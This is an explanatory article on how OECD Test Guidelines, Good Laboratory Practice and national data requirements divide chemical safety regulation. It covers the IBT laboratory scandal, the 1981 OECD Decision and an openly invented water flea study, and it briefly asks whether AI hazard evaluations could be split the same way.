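# OECD Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice: how chemical safety regulation separates the test from its conduct, and whether AI evaluation could do the same

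## Who decides what in a chemical safety test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of high-income countries, publishes two sets of international rules for testing whether chemicals harm people or the environment: the OECD Test Guidelines and the OECD Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (the GLP Principles). A company that wants to sell a pesticide, an industrial chemical or a food additive usually has to give a regulator evidence about the product's hazards and pay for that evidence itself. The rules let the regulator rely on experiments that it did not run or observe.

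A Test Guideline describes how to test for one endpoint, which is the specific effect or property being measured, such as eye irritation or whether water fleas stop moving within 48 hours. The collection contains more than 160 methods, according to the background note to the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). They cover physical and chemical properties, effects on human health and wildlife, breakdown and accumulation in the environment, and pesticide residues. The GLP Principles are a quality system with rules on how a laboratory plans, performs, monitors, records, archives and reports a safety study. They contain no test methods, and the same Principles apply to a feeding study in rats and to a measurement of how quickly a substance degrades in soil.

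National law, or EU law in the EU's member states, sets data requirements, which list the hazards a company must test for before it may sell a product. The receiving authority, the regulator to which the company submits the study, decides what to conclude from the results. Neither the Test Guidelines nor Good Laboratory Practice settles these questions.

A test on water fleas (*Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans) involves all four decisions. The law requires the manufacturer to supply data on short-term toxicity to aquatic invertebrates. OECD Test Guideline 202 sets the method, including the 48-hour exposure. The GLP Principles govern how the study is supervised and recorded, from the signed plan to the archive. The authority that receives the report then decides how the result affects the product's labelling, further testing or sale.

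### What Test Guidelines leave to the law

The OECD warns readers not to confuse Test Guidelines with data requirements, which it calls "the prerogative of national authorities". People often say that Test Guidelines determine what test a laboratory runs and GLP determines how, but the first half of that summary is misleading. A guideline can exist for decades without any given country requiring the test it describes. OECD (2015), a set of questions and answers, gives the example of a country that does not need data on acute inhalation toxicity but receives a properly conducted study on it anyway. That country's government decides how to use the study, if at all.

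Companies also use the guidelines without any law prompting them to, for example when they look for safer substitutes for a hazardous ingredient or advertise that their detergents have gone through OECD tests. The slogan would be more accurate if it assigned the "what" to the law and divided the "how" between the Test Guideline, which sets the design of the experiment, and the GLP Principles, which govern its conduct.

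The slogan persists because regulators tend to list a guideline number next to each hazard, so a company looking up its obligations finds the requirement and the method together. The two still come from different decisions, and an authority can change one without changing the other.

### Studies, sponsors and test facilities

The GLP Principles apply to non-clinical studies, which use no human subjects and can take place in a laboratory, in a greenhouse or in the field. The OECD Decision defines a study as an experiment, or a set of experiments, that examines a "test item" to obtain data on its properties or safety that are intended for submission to a regulatory authority. The same experiment falls outside the definition if its results are intended only for a scientific journal.

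The sponsor is whoever commissions, supports or submits the study, typically the manufacturer. The test facility is the people, premises and operational units that carry it out. The two may be separate firms under contract, but US pesticide rules explicitly count a laboratory as the sponsor if it both initiates and conducts the study. A company can therefore test its own product in its own building and submit the result, but the rules require a record that an outsider can check.

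### Industrial chemicals in the European Union

The EU's main law on industrial chemicals is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Its annexes list the data required, which increase with the quantity of a chemical that a company makes or imports. Annex VII applies from one tonne a year, and its section 9.1.1 requires short-term toxicity testing on invertebrates, preferably on *Daphnia*. Annex VIII adds a short-term test on fish, and Annex IX adds long-term tests on both invertebrates and fish.

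Each annex has two columns. The first lists the standard information, and the second lists the grounds on which a company may omit or replace a test. For the water flea test, those grounds include an existing long-term study on invertebrates and reasons to think that toxicity in water is unlikely, such as the substance being highly insoluble. The introduction to Annex VII in reachonline.eu's *Standard Information Requirements for Substances Manufactured or Imported* requires the company to declare any such omission in its registration dossier and give its reasons.

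Article 13(3), as reproduced in reachonline.eu's *General requirements for generation of information on intrinsic properties of substances*, lets companies use either the test methods in a separate Commission regulation or other international methods that the Commission or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recognises as appropriate. A company may use a different method only if it meets the conditions in Annex XI.

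The separate regulation, No 440/2008, draws heavily on the OECD's work. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573* (2025) added three OECD guidelines on environmental effects, including one that uses *Daphnia magna* to screen chemicals for juvenile hormone activity. For acute inhalation toxicity, it deleted the regulation's own description of the method and left a reference to OECD Test Guideline 403. The update amended only the list of methods, so it gave companies recognised ways to test without changing the obligations in the annexes of REACH.

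Article 13(4) requires toxicological and ecotoxicological tests to be conducted in compliance with the GLP Principles, which EU law reproduces in Directive 2004/10/EC, or with another international standard that the Commission or ECHA recognises as equivalent. According to the European Commission's *EU Legislation with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Provisions* (2024), no other standard has yet been recognised. Under the EU's regulation on classification and labelling, a laboratory running new tests for physical hazards may instead follow ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Legislators therefore decide whether a given test needs GLP, as well as which hazards to test for.

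ECHA, the receiving authority under REACH, worked through these layers in a September 2023 dispute over the solvent dimethyl glutarate (*Decision on a Compliance Check*, 2023). The registrants had submitted no water flea test on the substance itself. They relied instead on two *Daphnia magna* studies, from 1982 and 1990, of a mixture that contains it. REACH permits such inferences from a related substance, a practice regulators call read-across, but the related study must still cover what the normal test would have covered.

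ECHA compared both studies with Test Guideline 202. The 1990 study had lasted 24 hours, half the time set in the guideline, and neither laboratory had measured how much of the mixture was in the water. The registrants answered that measurement was unnecessary because the substance dissolves well, hardly evaporates and should not break down in neutral water, so the real concentration should match the intended one. ECHA replied by citing a plant growth study on the same mixture, in which the measured concentrations at the end were 62 to 72% of the intended ones. It rejected both water flea studies and ordered a new test.

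The registrants had supplied no long-term tests because they read the second column of Annex IX as permission to skip them for a substance that biodegrades readily and has no environmental hazard classification. ECHA held that the column gives no such permission. Better laboratory methods would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about which data the law required. The water flea studies, by contrast, failed because the experiments were inadequate to measure a hazard that everyone agreed the law covered.

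### Pesticides in the United States

US pesticide law draws the same lines more explicitly. Companies must register pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. The agency's data requirements are in Part 158 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in the government's online edition, the eCFR, as *Data Requirements for Pesticides* (2007). Part 158 lists the information that EPA typically needs. Its opening statement of scope excludes study protocols, methodology and standards for conducting or reporting tests, as well as how EPA evaluates the data or reaches its decisions.

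The water flea appears in section 158.630, in a table of tests on wildlife. EPA requires acute toxicity data on one freshwater invertebrate species for pesticides with outdoor uses on land, in water, in forests and around homes. The requirement is conditional for greenhouse and indoor products. The table also specifies which substance the laboratory must test, usually the technical grade of the active ingredient. If users apply a product directly to water, as with a mosquito larvicide, the laboratory must also test the formulated product. EPA can waive requirements that do not suit a product and can require more data when the standard list is not enough.

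The requirement is listed with the number 850.1010, which refers to one of EPA's own test guidelines. The agency circulated the guideline as a public draft, EPA's *OPPTS 850.1010 Aquatic Invertebrate Acute Toxicity Test, Freshwater Daphnids* (1996), in a series for companies that must submit test data under federal rules. Twenty years later, EPA (2016) announced the final version. Companies do not have to follow the guideline. Under section 158.70 in the eCFR, they may use any appropriate protocol that serves the purpose of the test and yields data of suitable quality. OECD methods also qualify, although EPA cautions that some of them are less restrictive than its own about such things as test duration and choice of species.

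Applicants have less freedom over conduct. Section 158.70 requires them to follow EPA's own version of GLP, Part 160 of the same title, which the eCFR publishes as *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989). Each study submitted under Part 160 must include a statement signed by the applicant, the sponsor and the study director. They must either declare that the study complied or describe in detail every way in which it did not. An applicant who neither sponsored nor conducted the study may instead declare that it does not know whether the study complied. A false statement can lead to the loss of the company's registration or to criminal prosecution. If the statement admits non-compliance, EPA "may refuse" to treat the data as reliable but does not have to.

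Section 158.70 also covers the final decision, on what a study is worth, and EPA's criteria there closely follow the division between design and conduct. On design, the agency considers whether the laboratory used generally accepted methods, took enough measurements for statistical reliability and included sufficient controls. On conduct, it considers whether the laboratory kept to the design and observed good laboratory practice, and whether the results were reproducible. A study has to satisfy EPA on both, and must also serve the purpose of the data requirement, so a well-documented experiment on the wrong question would fail.

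REACH restricts the choice of test method more than EPA does. It starts from a list of recognised methods and allows departures only under certain conditions, while EPA starts from the purpose of the test and treats its guidelines as one good way to achieve it. Their rules on how tests are conducted are much more alike, and both come from the idea that a regulator should be able to reconstruct what happened in the laboratory.

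### Good laboratory practice without an OECD method

The GLP Principles contain no test methods, so they also cover studies that follow no OECD Test Guideline. They require every study plan, the document that sets out a study's purpose and design before it starts, to identify the test method. Under the OECD Decision, the plan may refer to "the OECD Test Guideline or other test guideline or method". A laboratory can therefore follow EPA's guideline 850.1010, a protocol that a regulator has agreed for one unusual product, or a procedure that its own scientists developed, and still run the study under GLP.

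The OECD says its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which date from 1997, are still relevant despite advances in testing because they deal with the process a test facility uses, not the substance or the scientific approach. They therefore extend to kinds of test that nobody had envisaged when experts wrote them. The OECD issues extra guidance when a new technique raises practical problems, as it did for tests on cells and tissues outside a living animal.

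Because GLP is general, a regulator can infer from a claim of compliance that the study has a plan, a responsible director and traceable records, but not that the method can detect the hazard in question. A laboratory could document a 24-hour water flea test flawlessly and still leave ECHA without the 48-hour result it needs. For that reason, the OECD's 1981 Decision obliges countries to accept one another's data only when a study follows both the Test Guidelines and GLP. Each government still judges the risk for itself and decides whether to allow the product on its market.

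Developers and governments now also test artificial intelligence (AI) models for hazards, such as the ability to help with a biological or cyber attack. Could they set a test suite for each hazard, with fixed tasks and scoring rules, separately from the conduct rules for planning, running, recording, checking and reporting any evaluation?

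## 1972 to 1982: conduct rules and test methods are written separately, then joined

The conduct rules came first, from the United States. In the mid-1970s, government inspectors there found that they could not rely on many of the animal studies behind drugs and pesticides already on sale, and two agencies responded with rules on how laboratories should run and record their work. Experts from OECD countries negotiated the test methods separately, partly so that companies would not have to repeat the same experiment for each national regulator. The OECD joined the test methods and the conduct rules in May 1981.

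### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, tested other companies' products on animals. It performed 22,000 toxicology studies in a quarter-century, according to The Amicus Journal (1983), an American environmental magazine. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017) calls it the largest laboratory of its kind in the country and puts its share of all US toxicology tests at 35 to 40%.

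One of those studies concerned naproxen, an arthritis drug made by Syntex. IBT gave the drug to rats for 22 months and sent Syntex its report in March 1972. Syntex submitted the report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and food additives. The FDA approved the drug for sale in March 1976. That June, three FDA employees went to the laboratory to look at the records behind the report.

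At a U.S. Senate hearing on 10 March 1977, published as *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), FDA's acting commissioner, Sherwin Gardner, described what the inspectors had found. They could not be sure which animal was which. Original records were missing, information on survival was inadequate, and the examination of tissues had been careless. The laboratory had also departed from the study's protocol and had not told Syntex about some of the tumours it observed, so FDA had not heard about them.

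None of these faults lay in the choice of experiment. FDA considered a long-term animal study essential for any drug that people would take for years, and this was the only long-term cancer study of naproxen. Gardner said the agency would not have approved the drug if it had known about the study's condition. Yet the inspectors had not shown that naproxen was dangerous. Adrian Gross, an FDA veterinarian who took part in the inspection, told the hearing that there were some suggestions, but no definite evidence, that the drug might cause cancer, and that the poor study had left the question unresolved. Richard Crout, who directed FDA's Bureau of Drugs, said that "our case against the drug is not a safety case". The agency was trying to withdraw its approval because the application contained untrue statements.

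Withdrawal was slow because the law entitled Syntex to a hearing first. In August 1976, the company gave FDA three volumes of new data, including a reconstruction of the rat study, but the reconstruction did not change the agency's view. A repeat of the experiment had begun, with results due in late 1978. Meanwhile, Syntex kept selling the drug, distributing nearly 140,000 bottles of 100 tablets to the trade between December 1976 and February 1977.

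The second IBT study discussed at the hearing was for Monsanto, which made triclocarban, the antibacterial ingredient in most American deodorant soaps. FDA's advisers wanted to know the margin of safety, which is the ratio of the blood level that harms animals to the level people reach by washing with the soap. They had estimated it at 500 to 1,000 from IBT's interim reports. When FDA staff examined the raw data behind the final report, they could not work out how many animals had been in the study, how the laboratory had numbered them, or whether they had lived in single or group cages. Gross called it "a hopeless situation". Crout said that FDA knew about as much about triclocarban's safety as it had when it approved the ingredient in 1963.

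Some of the problems at IBT were due to fabrication. A former assistant toxicologist later testified that his superior had made up body weights to fill gaps in the laboratory's records for a study of polychlorinated biphenyls, a class of industrial chemicals. In October 1983, according to EPA (1983), a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government. However, either fraud or neglect could have caused much of what the FDA team described, and the records were too poor to show which.

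### How far the problem went

Other laboratories besides IBT were under suspicion. At the Senate hearing, FDA's chief counsel said that the agency had recommended grand jury inquiries in two other cases, involving the drug company Searle and a firm that the hearing's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, called Biometrics. The year before, a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on pesticides had received a letter complaining of "inaccurate, sloppy, and even fraudulent data" that industry had submitted to FDA and EPA.

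At first, nobody could say how many products the failures affected. FDA asked IBT for a list of every study it had performed on products the agency regulated, but IBT would not supply a complete list, and FDA had no legal power to demand one. From late 1979, pathologists from FDA, EPA, Canada and Sweden jointly audited IBT's studies. In April 1982, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of IBT studies were still in use in the United States.

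EPA determined that many IBT studies were invalid, but this did not always mean that inspectors had found a specific fault in the study. According to an unsigned copy of a page that appears to come from EPA's summary of the IBT review, some studies counted as invalid because the manufacturer had initially chosen not to audit them.

According to the same summary, reviewers first checked whether the raw data supported the final report. They went on to check whether a study met the agency's guidelines for studies used in registration only if it passed or was at least reliable enough to supplement other data. They then searched the rest of the chemical's file to see which invalid studies the manufacturer had to replace. EPA's reviewers were thus separating conduct from method before the agency had any binding rules on conduct, because they could not judge whether an experiment had enough rats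 without being able to establish how many it had used.

For the same reason, the remedy was a set of rules on conduct and records. A regulator could tell from a report whether the study had the right species, doses and duration, but not whether someone had invented a weight or mixed up two cages. A stricter test method would not have helped, because IBT could have invented those results too. To catch such problems, an inspector needed original records made at the time, kept, and labelled well enough to match them to individual animals.

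Good records would not have solved every problem at IBT. In 1975, the laboratory sent Monsanto a draft report describing one of its polychlorinated biphenyl products as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for the phrase "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed. With complete data, a regulator could have checked the new wording against the tumour counts. But a rule about records would still have allowed Monsanto to pay for the study and read the drafts.

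### FDA's rules on conduct

FDA published its proposed GLP regulations on 19 November 1976, five months after the naproxen inspection, and gave the public 120 days to comment. It held public hearings and received many objections, about half of them from manufacturers and private laboratories, before publishing the final version on 22 December 1978. Donald Kennedy, then FDA commissioner, answered the objections in a preamble with 253 numbered items. The watchdog group POGO (the Project On Government Oversight) reproduced several of his answers in a letter while pressing FDA to enforce the rules for medical devices.

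The requirement for a quality assurance unit, a monitoring group within the laboratory, attracted the most opposition in these passages, with more than 100 comments objecting to it. Some said the cost would drive small laboratories out of business. Others feared the unit would interfere with the scientific judgement of the people running the studies. The commissioner kept the requirement and described the unit's job as monitoring "the conduct and reporting" of studies, which does not include choosing the experiment.

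He also kept the requirement for standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for routine laboratory tasks. He argued that everyone working on a study should know and use the same procedures, because differences between staff could introduce systematic error. Laboratories could still write their own procedures, but FDA wanted them to have procedures and follow them, whatever the experiment.

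More than 20 comments asked FDA to exempt whole classes of product, such as medical devices. The commissioner refused. He wrote that safety decisions were important for all the products FDA regulated, so the processes for collecting the data "should be subjected to identical standards of quality and integrity". Elsewhere in the preamble, he acknowledged that these products pose quite different types of risk. A rule that applied to both a food colouring and an implant could require labelled samples and retained records, but it could not specify much about species, doses or study length, because the right choices would differ between products.

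The scope clause of the final regulations (FDA, 1978) fits this reading, because it covers good laboratory practices for "conducting" nonclinical studies that support applications to FDA. Sponsors and the agency's scientists, who reviewed each product, still handled questions about design. FDA had criticised IBT for departing from its protocol, and a conduct rule can require a laboratory to follow its protocol without specifying what the protocol should contain.

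The commissioner accepted that the rules would make testing more expensive and thought the gain in reliable data was worth it. FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, a set of questions and answers about the regulations, gives one estimate of the cost. The president of a large contract laboratory told the agency that a long-term rat study had cost about $80,000 three years earlier and now cost about $250,000. He attributed half of the increase to GLP, 30% to the larger numbers of animals in newer protocols, and 20% to inflation. By his figures, conduct rules had added about $85,000 to each study and changes in design about $51,000. This is one businessman's estimate, and FDA had made none of its own, but it shows that a laboratory could already estimate the cost of conduct rules separately from the cost of changes in test design.

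FDA also needed to check that laboratories followed its rules on records, so it drew up an inventory of toxicology laboratories in the United States and abroad, trained its investigators to evaluate them, and began a programme of periodic inspections. The naproxen inspection had been a response to suspicion about one laboratory, but under the new programme a laboratory could expect an inspection even if nobody had complained about it.

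### Test standards under the Toxic Substances Control Act

Medicines and pesticides already needed government approval before sale, but most industrial chemicals did not. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in October 1976, a month before FDA published its proposal. Section 4 lets EPA issue a test rule, which orders the manufacturers of a particular chemical to test it. Each test rule had to include "standards for the development of test data", which Congress defined to cover the effects to test for, the method to use, and anything else needed to make the data reliable.

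Although EPA could have read this as an instruction to write one comprehensive rulebook for each type of test, covering both the method and the record-keeping, it eventually gave the two parts different legal force. The conduct rules became two sets of binding regulations, one for pesticides and one for chemicals under TSCA. EPA announced them on 1 November 1983 and published them on 29 November. They set standards for running a laboratory, managing its animals, documenting the tests and handling the data.

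EPA cited IBT to explain the decision. It had proposed the standards after allegations that the laboratory had supplied falsified data, which EPA had used to register some pesticides. Many of these products then needed lengthy retesting. Federal Register (1999), a later notice about the same regulations, adds that some studies had been conducted so badly that EPA could not use the results in its decisions, and that some laboratories had cared for their animals poorly. According to EPA (2014), the agency tried to match the requirements and language of FDA's 1978 regulations. A laboratory that tested both drugs and pesticides could then run a single system.

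EPA issued the test methods as guidelines, an arrangement set out most clearly in its *Toxic Substances Control Act Test Guidelines* (1997). That document added 11 methods for testing health effects to the Code of Federal Regulations, but EPA explained that publication there "does not by itself impose obligations upon any person". A method becomes compulsory only when a test rule for a particular chemical refers to it. EPA wanted the methods in the Code so that it could enforce them once a test rule referred to them.

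Under TSCA, test methods can be as binding as conduct rules for a company subject to a test rule. The two differ in when the obligation arises. EPA has to decide for each chemical which effects are worth investigating, and it can choose the method at the same time. An inhalation test, for example, would be pointless for a substance that nobody could inhale. EPA has no comparable reason to decide for each chemical whether a laboratory should keep its raw data, so a single standing rule is enough.

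Pesticides fitted the same arrangement, with EPA's standing list of data requirements in place of test rules for individual chemicals.

### Two lines of work at the OECD

The OECD discussed chemicals throughout the 1970s, partly for economic reasons. If every country tested chemicals in its own way, a manufacturer would have to repeat studies for each market, and national rules could become a barrier to trade. In July 1977, the OECD Council, its governing body, adopted a recommendation on how to anticipate the effects of chemicals on people and the environment. In September 1978, the Council set up a Special Programme on the Control of Chemicals.

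A group of experts on GLP began work under the Special Programme in 1978. According to the foreword to OECD (1998), the United States led the group, which included experts from 17 countries, the European Commission, the World Health Organization and the International Organization for Standardization. The group started from the text FDA had published in 1976 and wrote the OECD Principles in 1979 and 1980. The foreword describes GLP as "a managerial concept".

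FDA had written its text for drugs, food additives and the other products it regulated. The OECD group was writing for industrial chemicals and pesticides as well, and for laboratories in countries with quite different legal systems. The group could borrow FDA's text because little of it depended on what the laboratory was testing. The common origin is still easy to see in FDA (2004), a chart comparing FDA's rules, EPA's rules and the OECD Principles.

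Separate expert groups drafted the test methods under an OECD testing programme that began in 1977. They divided the work into physical and chemical properties, degradation and accumulation, effects on wildlife, and short-term and long-term toxicity. These groups needed chemists, ecologists and toxicologists who could agree on details such as how long an exposure should last or how many animals to use. Another group, on "step systems", considered which tests a government should ask for and in what order. Different people therefore worked on the method, the conduct and the choice of tests, and the agreements they reached were not equally strong.

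### The Decision of 12 May 1981

The Council joined the Test Guidelines and the GLP Principles in the Decision on mutual acceptance of data. Its preamble cites the need to protect people and the environment, the cost of testing, and the shortage of laboratories and specialists. It also notes that member countries had already been applying both texts provisionally, so they had been tried before the Council adopted them.

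Part I is binding on member governments. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical in accordance with both the Test Guidelines and the GLP Principles, the data "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". A government that receives such a study may not ask for a repeat simply because the laboratory was in another country, but it still decides for itself what the results mean.

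A study has to meet both conditions. Under the Test Guidelines alone, governments would have had to accept studies from a laboratory like IBT as long as the report described the correct experiment, and under GLP alone they would have had to accept any carefully recorded study, whatever its method. Governments would have had little reason to give up their right to ask for a new study under either set of rules alone.

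The second paragraph of Part I limits the obligation further by defining "OECD Test Guidelines" and "OECD Principles of Good Laboratory Practice" as only the texts that the Council has adopted. A method that one country's regulator recommends or that a laboratory has developed does not qualify, however good it is. Other governments may still accept a study that uses it, but they do not have to.

Part II only recommends that member countries apply the Test Guidelines and the GLP Principles to chemical testing. A government could therefore decline to impose either on domestic laboratories and still comply with the binding part of the Decision, as long as it accepted qualifying studies from abroad. That choice would have hurt its own companies, since other countries would have had no duty to accept their data.

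Part II also instructed OECD committees to set up a mechanism for updating the Test Guidelines, so that experts could revise existing methods and add new ones. It separately instructed them to look for "internationally-harmonized approaches to assuring compliance" with the GLP Principles. The drafters evidently expected the test methods to go out of date and were concerned that laboratories might not follow GLP.

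The binding part of the agreement required governments to accept foreign studies that complied with GLP, but in 1981 they had no agreed way of checking whether a foreign laboratory complied. The IBT case had shown how little a regulator could learn from a report, since FDA had needed to visit the laboratory to discover the truth. The OECD did not adopt common arrangements for government inspection until 1989.

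The two annexes also differ in form. Annex I refers to the Test Guidelines, which the OECD publishes separately, and lists changes to them. The Council added six guidelines in May 1983 and another 13 in April 1984. Annex II contains the GLP Principles themselves, which fill only a few pages, and the Council did not revise them until 1997. Because the annexes are separate, the Council could add a method for a new endpoint without reopening the rules on study directors and archives.

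### The minimum data set of 1982

The 1981 Decision did not specify which tests a company had to perform before selling a chemical, and member countries already had different rules on this. A European Community directive of 1979 required manufacturers of new chemicals to submit the results of a basic set of tests. In the United States, TSCA required a manufacturer to notify EPA before producing a new chemical and to submit any data it had, but did not prescribe a standard set of tests.

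The OECD Council addressed the question in a second Decision, on 8 December 1982, concerning a minimum pre-marketing set of data. Like the first, it had a binding part and a recommended part. The binding part said that enough information on a new chemical's properties should be available before it went on the market to allow a meaningful assessment of its hazards. The Council only recommended the annex, which listed the data that would normally make up such an assessment. These included physical and chemical properties, short-term toxicity, tests for genetic mutations, breakdown in the environment, and effects on fish, water fleas and algae. The annex also allowed governments to leave out tests or ask for others.

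Both Decisions therefore bound governments, but the 1981 commitment was much more exact. A company with a qualifying study could name the guideline it had followed, and a government that refused to consider the study would clearly be breaking the agreement. The binding part of the 1982 Decision depended on the words "sufficient" and "meaningful", which each government could interpret for itself. The United States could keep its notification system and the European Community could keep its compulsory tests, while each accepted the other's data for any test it required.

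## The division at work: a water flea test under the 1997 Principles

The OECD Council revised the GLP Principles in 1997, and laboratories still follow that version. Its ten parts cover staff, quality assurance, buildings, apparatus, the animals or other systems that receive the chemical, the chemical itself, operating procedures, the running of a study, the report and the archive. Test Guideline 202 contains the instructions for a short-term test on water fleas.

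This section describes an invented study conducted under real rules. The law requires a manufacturer to have data on the short-term toxicity of a water-soluble solvent to aquatic invertebrates, so the manufacturer hires a contract laboratory. The details of the method come from the Official Journal of the European Union (2008), which printed the EU's version of the guideline as method C.2, with wording nearly identical to the OECD's.

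### Planning the study

The laboratory's management first appoints a Study Director, the one person responsible for the overall conduct of the study and for its report. The GLP Principles, annexed to the OECD Decision, require the Study Director to have suitable qualifications, training and experience. Management must also provide enough qualified staff and keep a master schedule, which lists the laboratory's studies so that managers can track them and see who is overloaded.

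The Study Director signs the study plan on 2 March, which officially starts the study, although testing has not begun. The plan names the solvent, the sponsor and the laboratory, states the study's purpose, and proposes dates for the experimental work. It also describes the design, including the species, measurements and statistical methods, and lists the records the laboratory will keep. For short studies that use routine techniques, the Principles allow a general plan with a supplement for each chemical, so a laboratory that often runs this test need not write a new plan each time.

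The two sets of rules meet mainly in clause 8.2, which requires the study plan to name the test method. Clause 8.3 then requires the laboratory to follow the plan. Once the plan names Test Guideline 202, a technician who uses too few animals has broken a GLP rule as well as departed from the guideline. If the plan had named a poor method, clause 8.3 would have required the laboratory to follow it.

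A Study Director therefore needs to know both texts, but the GLP Principles more thoroughly. OECD guidance on training for the job, reproduced by the Japan Society of Quality Assurance (JSQA, 2021), calls for a thorough understanding of the Principles and says that training "may include" a working knowledge of the Test Guidelines relevant to the type of study.

Quality assurance staff check that the plan contains everything the Principles require and document the check. They answer to management, know the test procedures and take no part in the study. They would object to a plan that omitted the test method or the sponsor.

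### Choosing the concentrations and preparing the animals

OECD's *Test No. 202* calls for at least five concentrations of the chemical, with at least 20 animals at each and another 20 in a control group that receives none. The animals should preferably be in four groups of five, with at least 2 ml of solution per animal. In the EU text, the concentrations should form a geometric series, preferably with each no more than 2.2 times the one below it. Ideally, the highest concentration immobilises every animal and the lowest has no visible effect. A laboratory that uses fewer than five concentrations has to justify this.

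The laboratory may first expose groups of five animals to widely spaced concentrations to find a suitable range. In this study, none of the animals stop swimming at 0.1 or 1 mg/l, four of the five stop at 10 mg/l, and all five stop at 100 mg/l. The Study Director chooses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mg/l for the main test, which will use 120 animals in 24 vessels.

The plan of 2 March left the concentrations open until after this trial, so the Study Director has to amend it. The GLP Principles define an amendment as an intended change to the plan after the study has started. The Study Director must justify, sign and date the amendment and keep it with the plan. The same five concentrations would satisfy the guideline without this paperwork, but the date lets a later reader confirm that the laboratory chose them before it saw the main results.

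The guideline names *Daphnia magna* as the preferred species. The animals must come from a healthy stock and be less than 24 hours old at the start of the test, and the guideline strongly recommends against using a mother's first brood. The GLP Principles set no species or age. They require the laboratory to record where its animals came from, when they arrived and in what condition. The laboratory must also isolate new arrivals until it knows they are healthy, and give them time to adjust to the test environment.

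The rules on the solvent also overlap. Under the guideline, the report must give the chemical's identity, purity and relevant physical properties. The GLP Principles also require the laboratory to identify the batch, record how much it received and used, and store the chemical away from the animal rooms. Because the manufacturer supplied the solvent, it and the laboratory need to agree on a way to verify that the bottle is labelled correctly. Without these records, a report could accurately describe the solvent even if the technician had used a different chemical.

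The laboratory's standard operating procedures describe how to move a newborn water flea from one beaker to another without injuring it, which neither the guideline nor the plan does. The GLP Principles define these as documented procedures for activities that study plans and test guidelines do not normally specify in detail. Here, they cover handling the animals, washing the glassware and calibrating the oxygen meter. Management approves the procedures, staff must have them at hand where they work, and the laboratory keeps old versions so that an auditor can find out which instructions applied on a given day.

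### The 48-hour exposure

On the morning of 10 March, a technician places the animals in the vessels. The guideline allows temperatures from 18 to 22 °C but requires each test to stay constant to within 1 °C, so the plan sets 20 °C. Nobody feeds the animals or aerates the water. After 24 and 48 hours, the technician gently agitates each vessel and counts as immobile any animal that cannot swim within the next 15 seconds, even if its antennae still move.

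| Solvent (mg/l) | Immobile at 24 h, out of 20 | Immobile at 48 h, out of 20 | Share at 48 h | Number predicted by fitted curve at 48 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 | 1 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 35% | 7.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 15 | 75% | 15.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 20 | 100% | 19.5 |

The guideline determines which numbers the technician has to collect, and GLP governs how the technician records them. Each number must be recorded directly, promptly, accurately and legibly, with a date and a signature or initials. At 4 mg/l, the technician adds up the four vessels and gets six, then counts again and finds seven. The technician must correct the total without making the six unreadable, and add the reason for the change, the date and initials. If the laboratory enters its counts on a computer, the system must keep the same history. An auditor can then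 distinguish a corrected mistake from a number that someone later changed to make the result look better.

The plan requires measuring the solvent at all five concentrations at the start and end of the test, but the technician breaks the container holding the final sample from the 4 mg/l vessels. Under the GLP Principles, this is a deviation, an unintended departure from the plan. The Study Director must describe and explain it, date the entry, and assess whether it harms the study.

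It does little harm. The laboratory has broken its own plan but still satisfied the guideline, which requires measurements only at the highest and lowest concentrations. The lowest fell from 0.97 to 0.91 mg/l and the highest from 15.8 to 14.9. Both stayed within 20% of the intended values, so the guideline allows the laboratory to base its results on the intended concentrations.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the Study Director had planned on four concentrations from the start, without a good reason, and the staff had followed that plan perfectly. There would be no deviation in the GLP sense, but the study would fall short of the guideline. GLP requires the laboratory to account for departures from the study plan, so the guideline has its own rule requiring the laboratory to explain any departure from the test method and say whether it affected the results.

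A member of the quality assurance staff watches the technician load the vessels on 10 March. The inspector checks whether the study staff have the plan and the operating procedures and are following them, then reports in writing to management and the Study Director. Inspections can also cover the facility as a whole, or a process it repeats in many studies.

### Calculating the EC50

Before calculating anything, the laboratory has to check whether the test is valid. Under the guideline, no more than 10% of the control animals may be immobile, and the water in the control and test vessels must still contain at least 3 mg/l of dissolved oxygen at the end. In this study, one of the 20 control animals is immobile, and the limit is two. The oxygen readings are 8.2 mg/l in the control and 7.9 mg/l at the highest concentration. If a test failed either criterion, the animals might have stopped swimming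 because they were sick or suffocating rather than because of the chemical.

The guideline also recommends regular tests with a reference substance, preferably every month and at least twice a year, to show that the laboratory's test conditions are reliable. For potassium dichromate, tests in several laboratories gave a 24-hour EC50 between 0.6 and 1.7 mg/l, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. A laboratory that obtained 5 mg/l would have reason to suspect its animals or its technique. This check on the laboratory's performance has to be in the guideline rather than in GLP because the right substance and the expected value depend on the test.

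The EC50 is the concentration that immobilises half the animals. The guideline leaves the choice of statistical method to the laboratory and gives probit analysis as an example. This method assumes that the share of immobile animals rises along an S-shaped curve as the concentration increases:

p = Φ(a + b log₁₀ C)

Here, p is the share of animals that are immobile, C is the concentration in mg/l, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The constant b determines how steeply the effect rises. A computer finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely. For the 48-hour data, a is about −2.64 and b is about 3.83. The last column of the table shows how closely the curve matches the counts. This simple version does not adjust for the one immobile control.

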